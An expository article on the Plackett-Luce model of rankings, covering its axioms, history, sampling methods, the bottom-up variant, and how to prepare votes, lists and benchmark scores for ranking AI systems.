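# The Plackett-Luce model of rankings and its use in ranking AI systems

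## What the model says about a ranking

The Plackett-Luce model assigns one positive number to each item and uses these numbers to calculate the probability of every possible ranking. It grew out of work on chess tournaments, the psychology of choice and elections, and evaluators now use it to rank AI systems.

Suppose an evaluator puts several hundred questions to three AI systems, A, B and C, and ranks the three answers to each question from best to worst. A usually comes first, B beats it on a fair number of questions, and C usually trails but occasionally comes first. The evaluator wants one number per system that summarizes these rankings, and also wants to know how often to expect an upset. Average place ignores the strength of the opposition, so third place behind two strong systems counts the same as third place behind two weak ones. The Plackett-Luce model instead fits a number for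 each system, called its worth, that reflects the strength of the opposition. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives this as a reason why one might prefer worths to average place for ranking racing drivers.

### Worth and the choice axiom

An *item* is one of the things in a ranking, here usually an AI system. A *ranking* is an ordering of items from best to worst, written A, B, C, or ABC for short. Each item has a positive number called its *worth*, which could represent an athlete's ability or a product's attractiveness (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019, *Modelling rankings in R*). Nobody observes worth directly, so one infers it from results. Other authors call it strength, skill or support.

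When someone picks one item from several, the probability of picking a given item is its worth divided by the total worth of all the items on offer. If A, B and C have worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then with all three on offer, A has a 50% chance of being picked, B 30% and C 20%. If A is removed, B's chance rises to 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and C's to 40%. The odds of picking B over C are 3 to 2 in both cases.

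That constancy is the *choice axiom*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward in 1959: the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is on offer. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, state it formally. Write T for the full set of items, S for some part of it, and p_T(i) for the probability that a choice from T falls on item i. The axiom then reads

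p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over every item k in S).

Luce's argument for it starts from the idea that people often choose in steps, first narrowing the options to a shortlist and then picking from it. The probability of choosing item i through shortlist S is the probability that the choice is in S times the probability of picking i from S. Luce argued that, for a simple decision, this product should not depend on the shortlist. If S is the whole set T, the product is p_T(i), so it must equal p_T(i) for every other shortlist containing i, which is the equation above.

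An item's worth can be defined as its probability of being chosen from the full set, times any positive constant. Under the choice axiom, the probability of choosing an item from any group is then its worth divided by the total worth of the items in that group, since the constant cancels. Conversely, any set of worths yields choices that obey the axiom. Assigning worths to AI systems in this way therefore assumes the choice axiom, which real comparisons can violate, for instance when a new system closely resembles A and takes most of its first places from A and few from B.

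### From choices to rankings

To get a ranking, repeat the choice. Pick one item from all of them and put it first, pick another from those still unplaced and put it second, and carry on until one item is left, which takes last place without a choice. Each step is a *stage*. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities at its stages. For items with worths w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, numbered in the order in which they finish,

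P = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ).

With worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 there are six possible rankings and two stages to each:

| Ranking | First place | Second place | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5/1.0 | 0.3/0.5 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 0.5/1.0 | 0.2/0.5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 0.3/1.0 | 0.5/0.7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 0.3/1.0 | 0.2/0.7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 0.2/1.0 | 0.5/0.8 | 0.125 |
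| C, B, A | 0.2/1.0 | 0.3/0.8 | 0.075 |

The most likely ranking, ABC, occurs on only three questions in ten, even though A's worth is two and a half times C's. The reverse, CBA, occurs on about one question in thirteen. An evaluator who sees CBA that often has no reason to suspect a faulty question or a careless judge.

Rankings are more predictable when the gaps in worth are larger. In *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*, Holý and Zouhar (2022) give an example with three teams, each with about 7.4 times the worth of the next. The teams finish in order from strongest to weakest with probability 76.3%, and in the reverse order with probability 0.2%.

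Multiplying the stages together requires a second assumption, because the choice axiom covers only single choices, not how a person or a benchmark produces a whole ranking. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020) point out in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that Luce needed a separate Ranking Postulate, which states that rankings come about through successive choices. Filling the places from last to first instead gives different probabilities.

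Bamber and colleagues also found a single condition that can replace both assumptions. Split the items into any two groups, S and T. The order within T must be independent of whether all of S finished ahead of T, and in what order. The probabilities in the table satisfy this condition. When C comes first, A beats B with probability 0.125/0.200, which is 0.625. Over all six rankings, A finishes above B with probability 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125, which is also 0.625. An evaluator might well doubt that real systems behave like this. If C wins mainly on questions in one language, for example, A could beat B much more or less often on those questions than on others.

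### Four properties

**Only ratios of worths matter.** Replacing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with 5, 3 and 2 leaves every fraction in the table the same, so a worth means nothing on its own and a convention has to fix the scale. One convention makes the worths add up to 1. Each worth is then the probability that the item comes first in a ranking of all of them, according to the documentation of the PlackettLuce package for the statistics language R. Under this convention, adding a system lowers the worths of the others. If a fourth system, D, has half the worth of A, rescaling lowers A from 0.5 to 0.4, B from 0.3 to 0.24 and C from 0.2 to 0.16, though none of them has got worse and the ratio of A to B is still 5 to 3. Comparing published worths across lists with different systems is therefore a mistake.

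Multiplying every item's strength by the same constant doesn't change the probabilities, so the model needs only n − 1 numbers to describe n items. Ten systems can finish in 3,628,800 orders, and nine numbers determine the probability of each. With so few parameters, the model has very little flexibility to fit data that don't follow its assumptions.

**The most probable ranking sorts the items from highest to lowest worth.** Mollica and Tardella (2015) note this in *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data*, and swapping two adjacent items in a ranking shows why. The swap leaves the product of the numerators unchanged and changes only one denominator, the total worth remaining after the upper of the two items is chosen. Putting the item with the larger worth first makes that total smaller and the ranking more probable. For example, if A, B and C have worths 0.5, 0.3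 and 0.2, changing BAC to ABC lowers the total remaining after first place from 0.7 to 0.5, which raises the probability by a factor of 0.7/0.5, from 0.214 to 0.300. Any ranking not sorted by worth has an adjacent pair whose swap would make it more probable, so only the sorted ranking can be the most probable.

**Rankings of a subset follow the same model with the same worths.** If C drops out or the evaluator ignores it, A finishes above B with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This matches the total probability of the three rankings in the table that put A above B. The two agree because placing C leaves the order of A and B undecided, and the first stage that places A or B chooses between them in proportion to their worths. Hunter calls this property internal consistency and proves it in general by summing over every position a dropped item could have taken and showing that the sum equals the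 formula for the smaller set.

Much of the model's practical use depends on this. Two evaluations rarely cover the same systems, and under the model one set of worths can describe both. Hunter fitted the worths of 83 drivers to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season. Each race had 42 or 43 drivers, and individual drivers entered anywhere from one race to all 36.

**With two items it is the Bradley-Terry model.** When only A and B are on offer there is one stage, and A beats B with probability

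worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B).

This is the Bradley-Terry model of pairwise comparisons, used in sport and, more recently, to rank chatbots. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot case, in which the items are language models and each comparison records which of two models gave the preferred answer to the same prompt. By the subset property, every pair within a longer ranking follows the same formula.

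Under the model, odds multiply along a chain, a consequence that Hamilton and colleagues trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955. A's odds against B are 5 to 3 and B's odds against C are 3 to 2. Their product is 5 to 2, which is A's odds against C. An evaluator can therefore predict a match between two systems that have never been compared, provided that both have been compared with a third. For the same reason, no set of worths can describe three systems that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

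Collecting whole rankings also takes far fewer runs than comparing pairs separately. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026) calculates the difference for twelve algorithms. Comparing every pair eight times takes 528 separate comparisons and 1,056 runs, while running all twelve algorithms on the same eight problems gives every pair its eight comparisons with only 96 runs. The 66 pairwise results within one ranking are not independent, since they come from the same twelve runs. The formula for a ranking avoids counting them as 66 separate matches because it gives a probability to the order as a whole.

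### Log-worths and the 400-point scale

Leaderboards usually show ratings rather than worths, and a rating is a worth on a logarithmic scale. The *log-worth* of an item is the natural logarithm of its worth. Multiplying all worths by a constant adds a constant to all log-worths, so only differences between log-worths matter. Some authors make the log-worths add up to zero, and others set one item's log-worth to zero. The ratio of two worths corresponds to a difference in log-worths, and the difference from A to C is the difference from A to B plus the difference from B to C.

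The customary unit comes from chess, where the rating system of Arpad Elo fixes it so that a gap of 400 points means a tenfold ratio of worths. The conversion is

rating = 400 × log₁₀(worth) + constant = 173.7 × log-worth + constant,

where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. A beats B with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula over again. If C sits at 1,000 points, then B, with one and a half times its worth, has 1,070, and A has 1,159. Neither the 1,000 nor any other single rating carries information. One can only read the gaps.

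Rating gaps are easy to overestimate. A system rated 400 points above another wins 91% of their comparisons. A 200-point lead gives 76%, a 100-point lead 64%, and a 20-point lead 53%. A system that leads a table by 20 points would lose 47 of every 100 comparisons with the runner-up, even if the evaluator knew both ratings exactly.

### Where the model came from

The two-item formula is the oldest part of the model. Ernst Zermelo, the German mathematician best known for set theory, published it in a paper on chess tournaments. Most authors date the paper to 1929, but Glickman prefers 1928 in *Introductory note to 1928*. Zermelo wanted to measure the strength of players who had not all met equally often. When everyone has played everyone the same number of times, sorting by fitted strength gives the same order as sorting by total score, so the new method was needed for incomplete tournaments.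 His worked example was the New York tournament of 1924, which the former world champion Emanuel Lasker had won. Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 that nobody had applied probability theory to the problem before.

The paper had almost no effect for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's work, and the model is named after them. Elo's ratings, which American chess adopted in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s, are based on the same formula. Glickman suspects that Elo had not read Zermelo either. Luce's 1959 book introduced the axiom, which extended the model from pairs to choices among any number of items.

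A formula for rankings of three items was published before the general one. Hunter credits it to Pendergrass and Bradley in 1960, while Dansie's doctoral thesis, *The Analysis of Permutations* (1988), credits Bradley and Terry. The statistician Robin Plackett gave the general formula for any number of items in a paper also titled *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975). His examples were votes "at elections and beanstores", and the elections were for local councils in England and Wales. Henery (2008), in *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races*, includes the model among those for the order in which horses finish.

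Plackett proposed a series of increasingly complex models. The simplest useful one is now called the Plackett-Luce model, a name that Hunter credits to John Marden in 1995. It gives each item one number, which earlier choices do not change. The next model gives a number to each ordered pair of items, so the remaining items' relative chances of coming third can depend on which item came second. For four items, these two models and the one after them need 3, 11 and 23 free numbers, and the last can reproduce any set of probabilities for the 24 possible rankings.

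## Drawing rankings from the top down and from the last place backward

The formula for the probability of a ranking also gives a way to draw rankings at random. An evaluator with worths for A, B and C can simulate as many rankings as needed and count how often C comes first, or measure how much a 500-question leaderboard changes by chance alone. With ten systems, drawing a few thousand rankings takes much less work than tabulating every possible one.

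The Plackett-Luce model draws a ranking from first place down, but an evaluator may care more about last place, for instance when deciding which system to drop or when the contest removes players one at a time. There are two ways to work backward from last place. One is to keep the top-down model and calculate how likely each item is to come last, then second to last, and so on. The other is to use a different model, called the bottom-up model, which removes items one at a time with probability proportional to the reciprocal of their worth. The two are easy to confuse, but they give different probabilities for the same worths.

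### Drawing from the top down

The direct method goes through the stages in order and lets a random number make the choice at each one.

Suppose A, B and C have worths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. First place goes to A if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, to B if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and to C if it is above 0.8. If the number is 0.62, B comes first. A and C then split the interval from 0 to 1 in the ratio 5 to 2, so A takes second place if a new random number is below 0.714. If that number is 0.31, the ranking is B, A, C.

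Mollica and Tardella (2014), in *Epitope Profiling via Mixture Modeling of Ranked Data*, describe an older way to picture the same process. A vase holds an unlimited number of labelled balls, in proportions that match the worths. Someone draws balls one after another and writes down each label the first time it appears. This avoids recalculating totals, but many draws are repeats when the worths are very unequal. If one system holds 99% of the worth and has taken first place, filling second place takes 100 draws on average.

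The vase also explains a less obvious way to generate these rankings, described in *Choosing to Rank* (Ragain and Ugander, 2018). The items are kept in a list, and whenever someone looks one up, it moves to the front. If people look up items in proportion to their worths, the order of the list in the long run follows the top-down model. The front item is the one looked up most recently, so reading the list from the front amounts to reading the lookups backward in time and skipping repeats.

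The direct method handles n items at the first stage, n − 1 at the second, and so on, for a total of roughly n²/2 steps per ranking. That is few steps for ten AI systems, but half a million for a thousand documents, and some applications need many rankings. *PLR* (2026), for example, searches for a good order for the worked examples in a language model's prompt. It draws many orders, scores them, keeps the best and fits a new Plackett-Luce distribution to those. Choosing one item at a time would be slow, so it uses a shortcut that needs only one sort per order.

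### Two shortcuts that sort

The shortcut adds random noise to the log-worths:

1. For each item, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculate −ln(−ln u). This is *Gumbel noise*.
2. Add the noise to the item's log-worth.
3. Sort the items from the highest sum to the lowest.

The other shortcut gives each item a random waiting time:

1. For each item, draw a random number u between 0 and 1.
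2. Divide −ln u by the item's worth. The result is an *exponential* waiting time, which averages 1 divided by the worth, so strong items tend to finish early.
3. Sort the items from the shortest time to the longest.

Here is one draw done both ways with the same random numbers:

| Item | Worth | u | Waiting time | Log-worth | Gumbel noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.20 | 3.22 | −0.69 | −0.48 | −1.17 |
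| B | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.70 | −1.20 | 0.67 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.78 | −1.61 | 1.03 | −0.58 |

Both columns give the ranking B, C, A. They always agree because each item's sum is minus the logarithm of its waiting time, so the item with the shortest time has the highest sum.

Dividing time into very short ticks shows why the waiting times produce the top-down model. At each tick, every item still waiting has a tiny chance of finishing, proportional to its worth. When an item finishes, the chance that it is A equals A's worth divided by the total worth of the items still waiting, which is the rule for a stage. Each remaining item's chance stays the same from tick to tick, so the same rule, applied to the items left, gives the chances for the next finisher. With ticks of nonzero length, two items could finish together. *Modelling and analysis of rank ordered data with ties* (2022) builds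 a model on such ticks and proves that it approaches the Plackett-Luce model as the chance of finishing at any one tick shrinks to zero.

*Low-variance Black-box Gradient Estimates for the Plackett-Luce Distribution* (2019) derives the same result algebraically from the Gumbel sums and also shows how to go from a ranking back to the scores behind it. In terms of waiting times, the gap before each finish follows an exponential distribution whose rate is the total worth of the items yet to finish. For the ranking B, C, A, the rate is 1 before B finishes, 0.7 before C and 0.5 before A.

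Independent noise gives the Plackett-Luce model if and only if it comes from Gumbel distributions with the same scale for every item, a result that John Yellott published in 1977 and *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) restates. Doubling the noise without changing the log-worths still gives a Plackett-Luce model, but replaces every worth with its square root, so A would beat B 56% of the time instead of 62.5%.

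Oosterhuis (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness*, notes that the Gumbel shortcut takes about as many steps as a sort, on the order of n log n. For a thousand items that is about 10,000 steps instead of half a million. Drawing only the first few places takes even less computation. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) points out that the same noisy sums can be used for every place, so the k highest sums are a draw of the first k places. A program can therefore go through the items one at a time and keep only the k highest sums so far in memory. According to *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019), few people knew of the link between this trick and the Plackett-Luce model at the time. The trick is now routine in research on search engines. For example, Oosterhuis,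 Jagerman and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*, sample rankings this way to train the scoring model.

### The chance of coming last

A system's chance of coming first is its share of the total worth. Its chance of coming last is harder to compute, because last place goes to whichever system remains after all the other stages.

For A to come last, both B and C must beat it. Start from 1 and subtract the chance that A beats B (0.625) and the chance that A beats C (0.714). This subtracts the cases in which A beats both of them twice, so add their probability back once. That is A's chance of coming first, 0.5. The answer is 1 − 0.625 − 0.714 + 0.5 = 0.161. The same sum gives 0.325 for B and 0.514 for C. In general,

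P(x comes last) = sum over every group Y of the other items of (−1)^|Y| × w(x) / (w(x) + w(Y)),

where |Y| is the number of items in Y, w(Y) is their total worth, and the empty group contributes 1. Mathematicians call this pattern of adding and subtracting *inclusion-exclusion*. de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, prove that worst-choice probabilities follow from best-choice probabilities in this way for any probability distribution over rankings, and that the reverse also holds.

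The sum has 512 terms for ten systems and more than half a million for twenty. Using waiting times takes less computation. Item x comes last if every other item finishes before it. Item j has finished by time t with probability 1 − e^(−w(j)t), so the probability that x comes last is the product of these probabilities over all the other items, averaged over x's possible finishing times. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) uses an integral of this kind for a more general quantity, the probability that a given group of items fills the top places in any order. The integral runs over one variable however many items there are, so it is still easy to compute for twenty systems. If two decimal places are enough, an evaluator can also draw 10,000 rankings by sorting and count how often x comes last.

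### Drawing the same distribution backward

With last-place probabilities in hand, one can draw from the top-down model in reverse:

1. Draw the last item using the last-place probabilities.
2. For each remaining item x, calculate the chance that the other remaining items fill all the places above it. Multiply this by x's worth divided by the combined worth of x and the items already placed.
3. Draw the next item up with probability proportional to these products, and repeat until one item is left for first place.

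C can finish last in two ways. The order B, A, C has probability 0.214, because B comes first with probability 0.3 and A then beats C with probability 0.5/0.7. The order A, B, C has probability 0.300, because A comes first with probability 0.5 and B then beats C with probability 0.3/0.5. Given that C is last, A therefore finishes ahead of B with probability 0.300/0.514, or 0.583.

Given that C is last, A beats B with probability 0.583, below its usual 0.625, because C is more likely to finish last when B wins. If A comes first, C finishes last by losing to B, which happens 60% of the time. If B comes first, C finishes last by losing to A, which happens 71% of the time. The odds of A over B therefore fall from 5:3 to 7:5, the ratio of their worths after adding C's worth to each (0.5 + 0.2 to 0.3 + 0.2). After the first backward step, the original worths no longer give the right probabilities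 for the remaining items.

The later steps depend on which items have already been placed, but not on the order of those items. Ragain and Ugander argue instead that with four or more items no set of elimination probabilities can reproduce the top-down model, because the order of the bottom two would influence the top two. Their own example contradicts this. It has four items with worths 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When the two weakest fill the bottom two places, the strongest beats the second strongest with probability 0.538, whichever of the weak pair came last. The steps above calculate the correct elimination probabilities, but they can't be obtained from any fixed set of worths.

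A ranking drawn from the top down can be read from the bottom, so simulating rankings doesn't require the backward calculation. That calculation is for questions such as how the leaders are likely to have finished, given that a particular system came last.

### The bottom-up model

The bottom-up model takes the simplicity of the top-down recipe and applies it to elimination:

1. Calculate the reciprocal of each item's worth.
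2. Pick one of the remaining items with probability proportional to these reciprocals, and give it the lowest open place.
3. Repeat until one item is left, which takes first place.

Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2014), in *Learning Rank Functionals*, motivate the backward model with search results. The item at the bottom of a list is the least relevant, so an item's chance of being placed there should fall as its worth rises, and the reciprocal of its worth is a natural choice. They note that the resulting model generally differs from the top-down one.

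In the running example the reciprocals are 2, 3.33 and 5. C goes out first with probability 5/10.33, or 0.484. B then goes out before A with probability 3.33/5.33, or 0.625. Multiplying the two gives 0.302 for the ranking A, B, C. Here are all six rankings under both models:

| Ranking | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| A, C, B | 0.200 | 0.230 |
| B, A, C | 0.214 | 0.181 |
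| B, C, A | 0.086 | 0.116 |
| C, A, B | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| C, B, A | 0.075 | 0.077 |

The two models nevertheless agree on every pair. Adding up the three bottom-up rankings that put A ahead of B gives 0.3024 + 0.2304 + 0.0922 = 0.625, the same as before. The reason is that removing a third item leaves the order of A and B open, and the first removal that touches either of them takes B with probability

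(1/w(B)) / (1/w(A) + 1/w(B)) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)),

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The same holds for any pair among any number of items. A chatbot leaderboard that collects only votes between two answers therefore contains no information about which model is right. To compare the models, an evaluator needs judgements on three or more systems at once.

The sorting shortcuts also work for the bottom-up model if Gumbel noise is subtracted from the log-worths instead of added, with the results still sorted from highest to lowest. Equivalently, each item can be given a random exponential lifetime whose mean is its worth. The item that lasts longest ranks first, whereas in the top-down model the item with the shortest time ranks first.

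As a result, the two models produce different kinds of surprise. Gumbel noise has a longer tail on the high side than on the low side, so when it is added, large surprises are usually good. C wins 20% of the time under the top-down model and 17% under the bottom-up model. A comes last 16% of the time under the top-down model and 19% under the bottom-up model. An evaluator choosing between them could ask whether weak systems sometimes give brilliant answers or strong systems sometimes fail badly.

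### How many rankings it takes to tell the models apart

The largest gap in the table is 0.033. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reports a computer search showing that with three items the gap for any one ranking never exceeds 0.05, whatever the items' worths. Yellott concluded that an experiment could hardly detect such a gap, which was reasonable for a psychologist with a few dozen subjects but is too pessimistic for a benchmark with thousands of questions.

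If the top-down model is true, the log-probability of an observed ranking is on average 0.015 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) higher under that model than under the bottom-up model. At that rate, it takes about 200 rankings to reach the roughly 3 nats that make the data twenty times as probable under the top-down model. By a normal approximation, the bottom-up model still fits better by chance about one time in nine after 200 rankings, and about one time in 23 after 400. Refitting the bottom-up worths to give that model its best chance only lowers the average difference to about 0.014 nats.

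A longer ranking that includes A, B and C carries at least as much evidence as a ranking of those three alone, because under both models their order within the longer list has the same probabilities as in the table. A ranking of ten systems that includes these three therefore carries at least 0.015 nats. The evidence also depends on how far apart the systems' worths are. Ragain and Ugander measured the distance from each three-item top-down model to the closest bottom-up one, and found that this distance falls to zero when all worths are equal and when one item has practically all the worth.

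Although the difference is small, careless handling of data can lead someone to fit the wrong model. Ragain and Ugander mention a widely used set of sushi preferences whose publisher first described the scale backward. Anyone who fitted the top-down model to those reversed lists was fitting the bottom-up model to the real ones, with each item's worth replaced by its reciprocal.

### Why the choice axiom works in only one direction

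In 1959 Luce showed that under the choice axiom, the probability of a ranking nearly always depends on whether a person builds it from the best item down or from the worst item up. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) gives the example of psychologists asking people to rank seven shades of red by brightness, where intuitively, starting from the dimmest ought to make no difference.

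Yellott gives the exact conditions, in a version that Block and Marschak published in 1960. There must be at least three items, and the person ranks them under both instructions. The theorem then makes three assumptions:

1. Choices and rankings fit together. The chance of picking an item as best from a set equals the chance of ranking it ahead of everything else in that set, and likewise for worst.
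2. Under either instruction, the person builds the ranking by successive independent choices.
3. Rankings that express the same order have the same probability under both instructions.

Assumptions 1 and 2 together imply the choice axiom for best choices and, separately, for worst choices. Adding assumption 3 forces every item to have the same worth, so all rankings are equally likely.

The proof starts with pairs, which must have the same probabilities in both directions. This requires the worths for elimination to be the reciprocals of the ordinary worths, apart from a common factor. The top-down and bottom-up formulas must also give the same probability for every ranking. If A, B and C have worths a, b and c, equating the two formulas for the ranking A, B, C and cancelling gives b² = ac, so the worth of the middle item must be the geometric mean of the other two. The ranking B, A, C likewise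 requires a² = bc. Both equations can hold only if a, b and c are equal.

The condition also explains the pattern in the table. For the ranking A, B, C, b² is 0.09 and ac is 0.10, so the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.300 top-down and 0.302 bottom-up. For A, C, B, c² is 0.04 and ab is 0.15, and the probabilities are 0.200 top-down and 0.230 bottom-up. Compared with the top-down model, the bottom-up model gives higher probability to rankings with a weak item in the middle and lower probability to those with a strong one there.

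De Palma and Kilani show that dropping the assumption of independent choices does not avoid this result. They assume only that some probability distribution over rankings without ties exists, and that the choice axiom holds for both the best and the worst item of every subset. It still follows that in any set, all items are equally likely to be best and equally likely to be worst.

Yellott traces the conflict to the asymmetry of Gumbel noise. Ranking from last place backward reverses the sign of the noise, and the result no longer has a Gumbel distribution. Symmetrical noise, such as the normal noise in the older model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, has the same distribution when its sign is reversed, so rankings built on it do not depend on the direction. But Thurstone's model does not satisfy the choice axiom and has no simple formula for the probability of a ranking.

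### Filling the places in any order

A judge comparing eight answers may spot the best and the worst first and sort out the middle later. In 1968, the psychologist A. A. J. Marley described rankings built from a mixture of best and worst choices, according to *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020). Mollica and Tardella's *extended Plackett-Luce model* also estimates the order in which places are filled from the data. It has one positive number per item, plus a list of which place is filled at each stage. At each stage, each unplaced item gets the place with probability proportional to its number. With three items, the list 1, 2, 3 gives the top-down model and the list 3, 2, 1 gives the bottom-up model. Mollica and Tardella developed the extended model for a medical study that ranked fragments of a cancer protein by how strongly patients' antibodies bound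 to them.

The numbers in the extended model are not always worths. When places are filled from last to first, a high number means a high chance of coming last. Suppose instead that the judge fills first place, then last, then the middle, and A, B and C have the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The most probable ranking is then A, C, B. B's higher number makes it likelier than C to come first, but also likelier than C to come last once A has taken first place. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020), in *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, stress that nobody can interpret the numbers without knowing the order of filling. When setting prior beliefs, they therefore rearrange the numbers for each filling order so that the most probable ranking stays the same.

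The model is defined only for complete rankings, so it cannot use lists that leave systems out. Ten systems have 3.6 million possible filling orders, and Johnson and colleagues think calculating the probability of each one is feasible for perhaps five items and not many more. Several quite different orders can also fit the same data about equally well, so a search can get stuck in the wrong region. Johnson and colleagues use a sampling method that runs linked simulations in parallel so that the search can jump between regions.

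Some surveys ask people for only the best and the worst item. De Palma and Kilani report that most software for these surveys uses a simpler mixture, which multiplies the top-down probability of the best pick by a reciprocal-worth probability for the worst pick among the rest. Each item keeps a single worth with its ordinary meaning.

### When elimination is the natural description

The bottom-up model is the obvious candidate when a contest removes one player at a time, as in Agent Island, an elimination game for AI systems. It also suits a judge who repeatedly discards the worst remaining answer until one is left. The top-down model suits a voter who lists a favorite and then a second choice.

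Motor racing is a less clear case, because cars that break down leave the race one after another, which looks like elimination, while the leaders at the finish are competing to be first. Statisticians have built ranking models for such results, including Graves, Reese and Fitzgerald (2003) in *Hierarchical Models for Permutations*. Johnson and colleagues, who apply the extended model to Formula One, say that an order of filling places plainly does not apply there, since the data are just finishing orders. They treat the extra flexibility as a way to fit the data better, and the same approach makes sense for most AI benchmarks. When an evaluator scores ten systems separately on a question and sorts the scores, nobody chooses or eliminates anything, so only the fit to the data can favor one direction over the other.

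Lists that stop after the first few places are another reason for caution with the bottom-up model. Under the top-down model, the probability of such a list is the product of the probabilities of its first few stages. The bottom-up model eliminates the unlisted items first, in an unknown order, and those eliminations affect the probability of what remains. Ragain and Ugander offer a workaround that ignores those eliminations and treats every possible group of k items as equally likely to fill the top k places. It is easy to calculate, but it discards the information about which items made the top k. For the top three of ten systems, it caps the probability of any list at 1 in 120, even if the same three systems beat the other seven on every question.

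## Preparing the data: votes, lists, ties and who meets whom

To fit the Plackett-Luce model, an evaluator converts every raw result into stages, recording for each one which system won and which systems it beat. Votes, lists and benchmark scores can all be converted this way, but they supply different numbers of stages. Leaving some of the losers out of a stage is an easy mistake, and it changes the fitted worths.

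### Turning raw results into stages

Suppose A, B, C and D have worths 4, 3, 2 and 1. Here are five kinds of result and their probabilities:

| Raw result | What to record | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Vote between two answers | A over B | 4/7 = 0.571 |
| Full list of all four | A, B, C, D | 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133 |
| Full list of three, D not shown | A, B, C | 4/9 × 3/5 = 0.267 |
| Top choice from all four | A over B, C and D | 4/10 = 0.400 |
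| Top two from all four | A, then B, over C and D | 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.200 |

A judge's note that reads "A, B" is ambiguous. If the judge saw only those two answers, it means only that A beat B. If the judge saw answers from A, B, C and D and listed the best two, it also means that A and B both beat C and D. Turner and colleagues call the first case a subset ranking and the second a top-n ranking, and five of the six software packages they compared handle only one of the two. Their own package accepts subset rankings and codes an absent system as 0. Entering a top-two list that way, with C and D coded as 0, loses the information that A and B beat them. It is safer to store the names of all the systems shown with every result, even when the judge named only a winner.

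To turn benchmark scores into rankings, the evaluator runs every system on each dataset and sorts the scores within that dataset, so each dataset contributes one full list. Sorting avoids the problem of incompatible scales. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* gives the example of two optimization algorithms that reach 47.3 and 52.1 on the same problem. Their order is clear, but nobody can tell whether 4.8 is a large gap without knowing how hard it is to close. Rescaling all scores to a 0 to 1 range does not solve this, because a third algorithm with an extreme score can move the ends of the scale and change the gap between the first two.

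Converting scores to rankings discards the size of the differences, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. If scores are comparable across datasets, an analysis that uses their size needs fewer datasets to reach the same conclusion. If every score past some target is good enough, the evaluator can set all of those scores to the target before sorting, which turns them into ties. Questions marked only right or wrong produce almost nothing but ties.

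### Pairs or lists

Ranking full lists takes far fewer runs than testing pairs separately. In the earlier example, comparing every pair of 12 algorithms eight times took 96 runs with full rankings and 1,056 with pairwise testing. Full rankings took one-eleventh as many runs because each run in a list is compared with eleven others instead of one.

That figure overstates the gain in precision, because the 66 pairwise results in a list are not independent. The formula for a ranking implies that, when systems are evenly matched, a stage with m systems in the running carries as much information as 2(1 − 1/m) independent votes spread evenly over the pairs. This is one vote for a stage with two systems and 1.83 for a stage with twelve. The eleven stages of a full list add up to 17.8 votes, so eight lists carry as much information as about 142 votes. Collecting that many independent votes would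 take about 285 runs, roughly three times as many as the lists need.

By the same rule, picking the best answer counts for less than two votes, whether there are 12 answers or a thousand. Listing the top three of 12 counts for 5.5 votes. Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, prove more generally that, for systems of unequal worth, standard errors get smaller as lists fill more places.

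Lists may not save human raters any work. Sorting 12 answers by comparing two at a time takes about 30 comparisons, so eight lists take roughly 240 comparisons to give as much information as 142 votes. The rater reads fewer answers but makes more comparisons. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) gives the difficulty of ranking several similar candidates as one reason why researchers have mostly asked people about pairs. An AI model used as a judge can rank several outputs in one request and does not tire.

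Lists also require a stronger assumption than pairwise votes, which require only that one worth per system describes every match. Lists require the choice axiom as well, which judges could easily violate, for instance if a very long answer makes a medium-length one look concise.

### Splitting a list into pairs

*Rank breaking* means splitting a list into the pairwise results it implies and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those. It lets an evaluator use pairwise software on lists. It also helps when a record is incomplete and its exact probability is hard to compute. For example, if a judge reveals only which answer came tenth and which nine ranked above it, the exact probability is a sum over all 362,880 possible orders of those nine.

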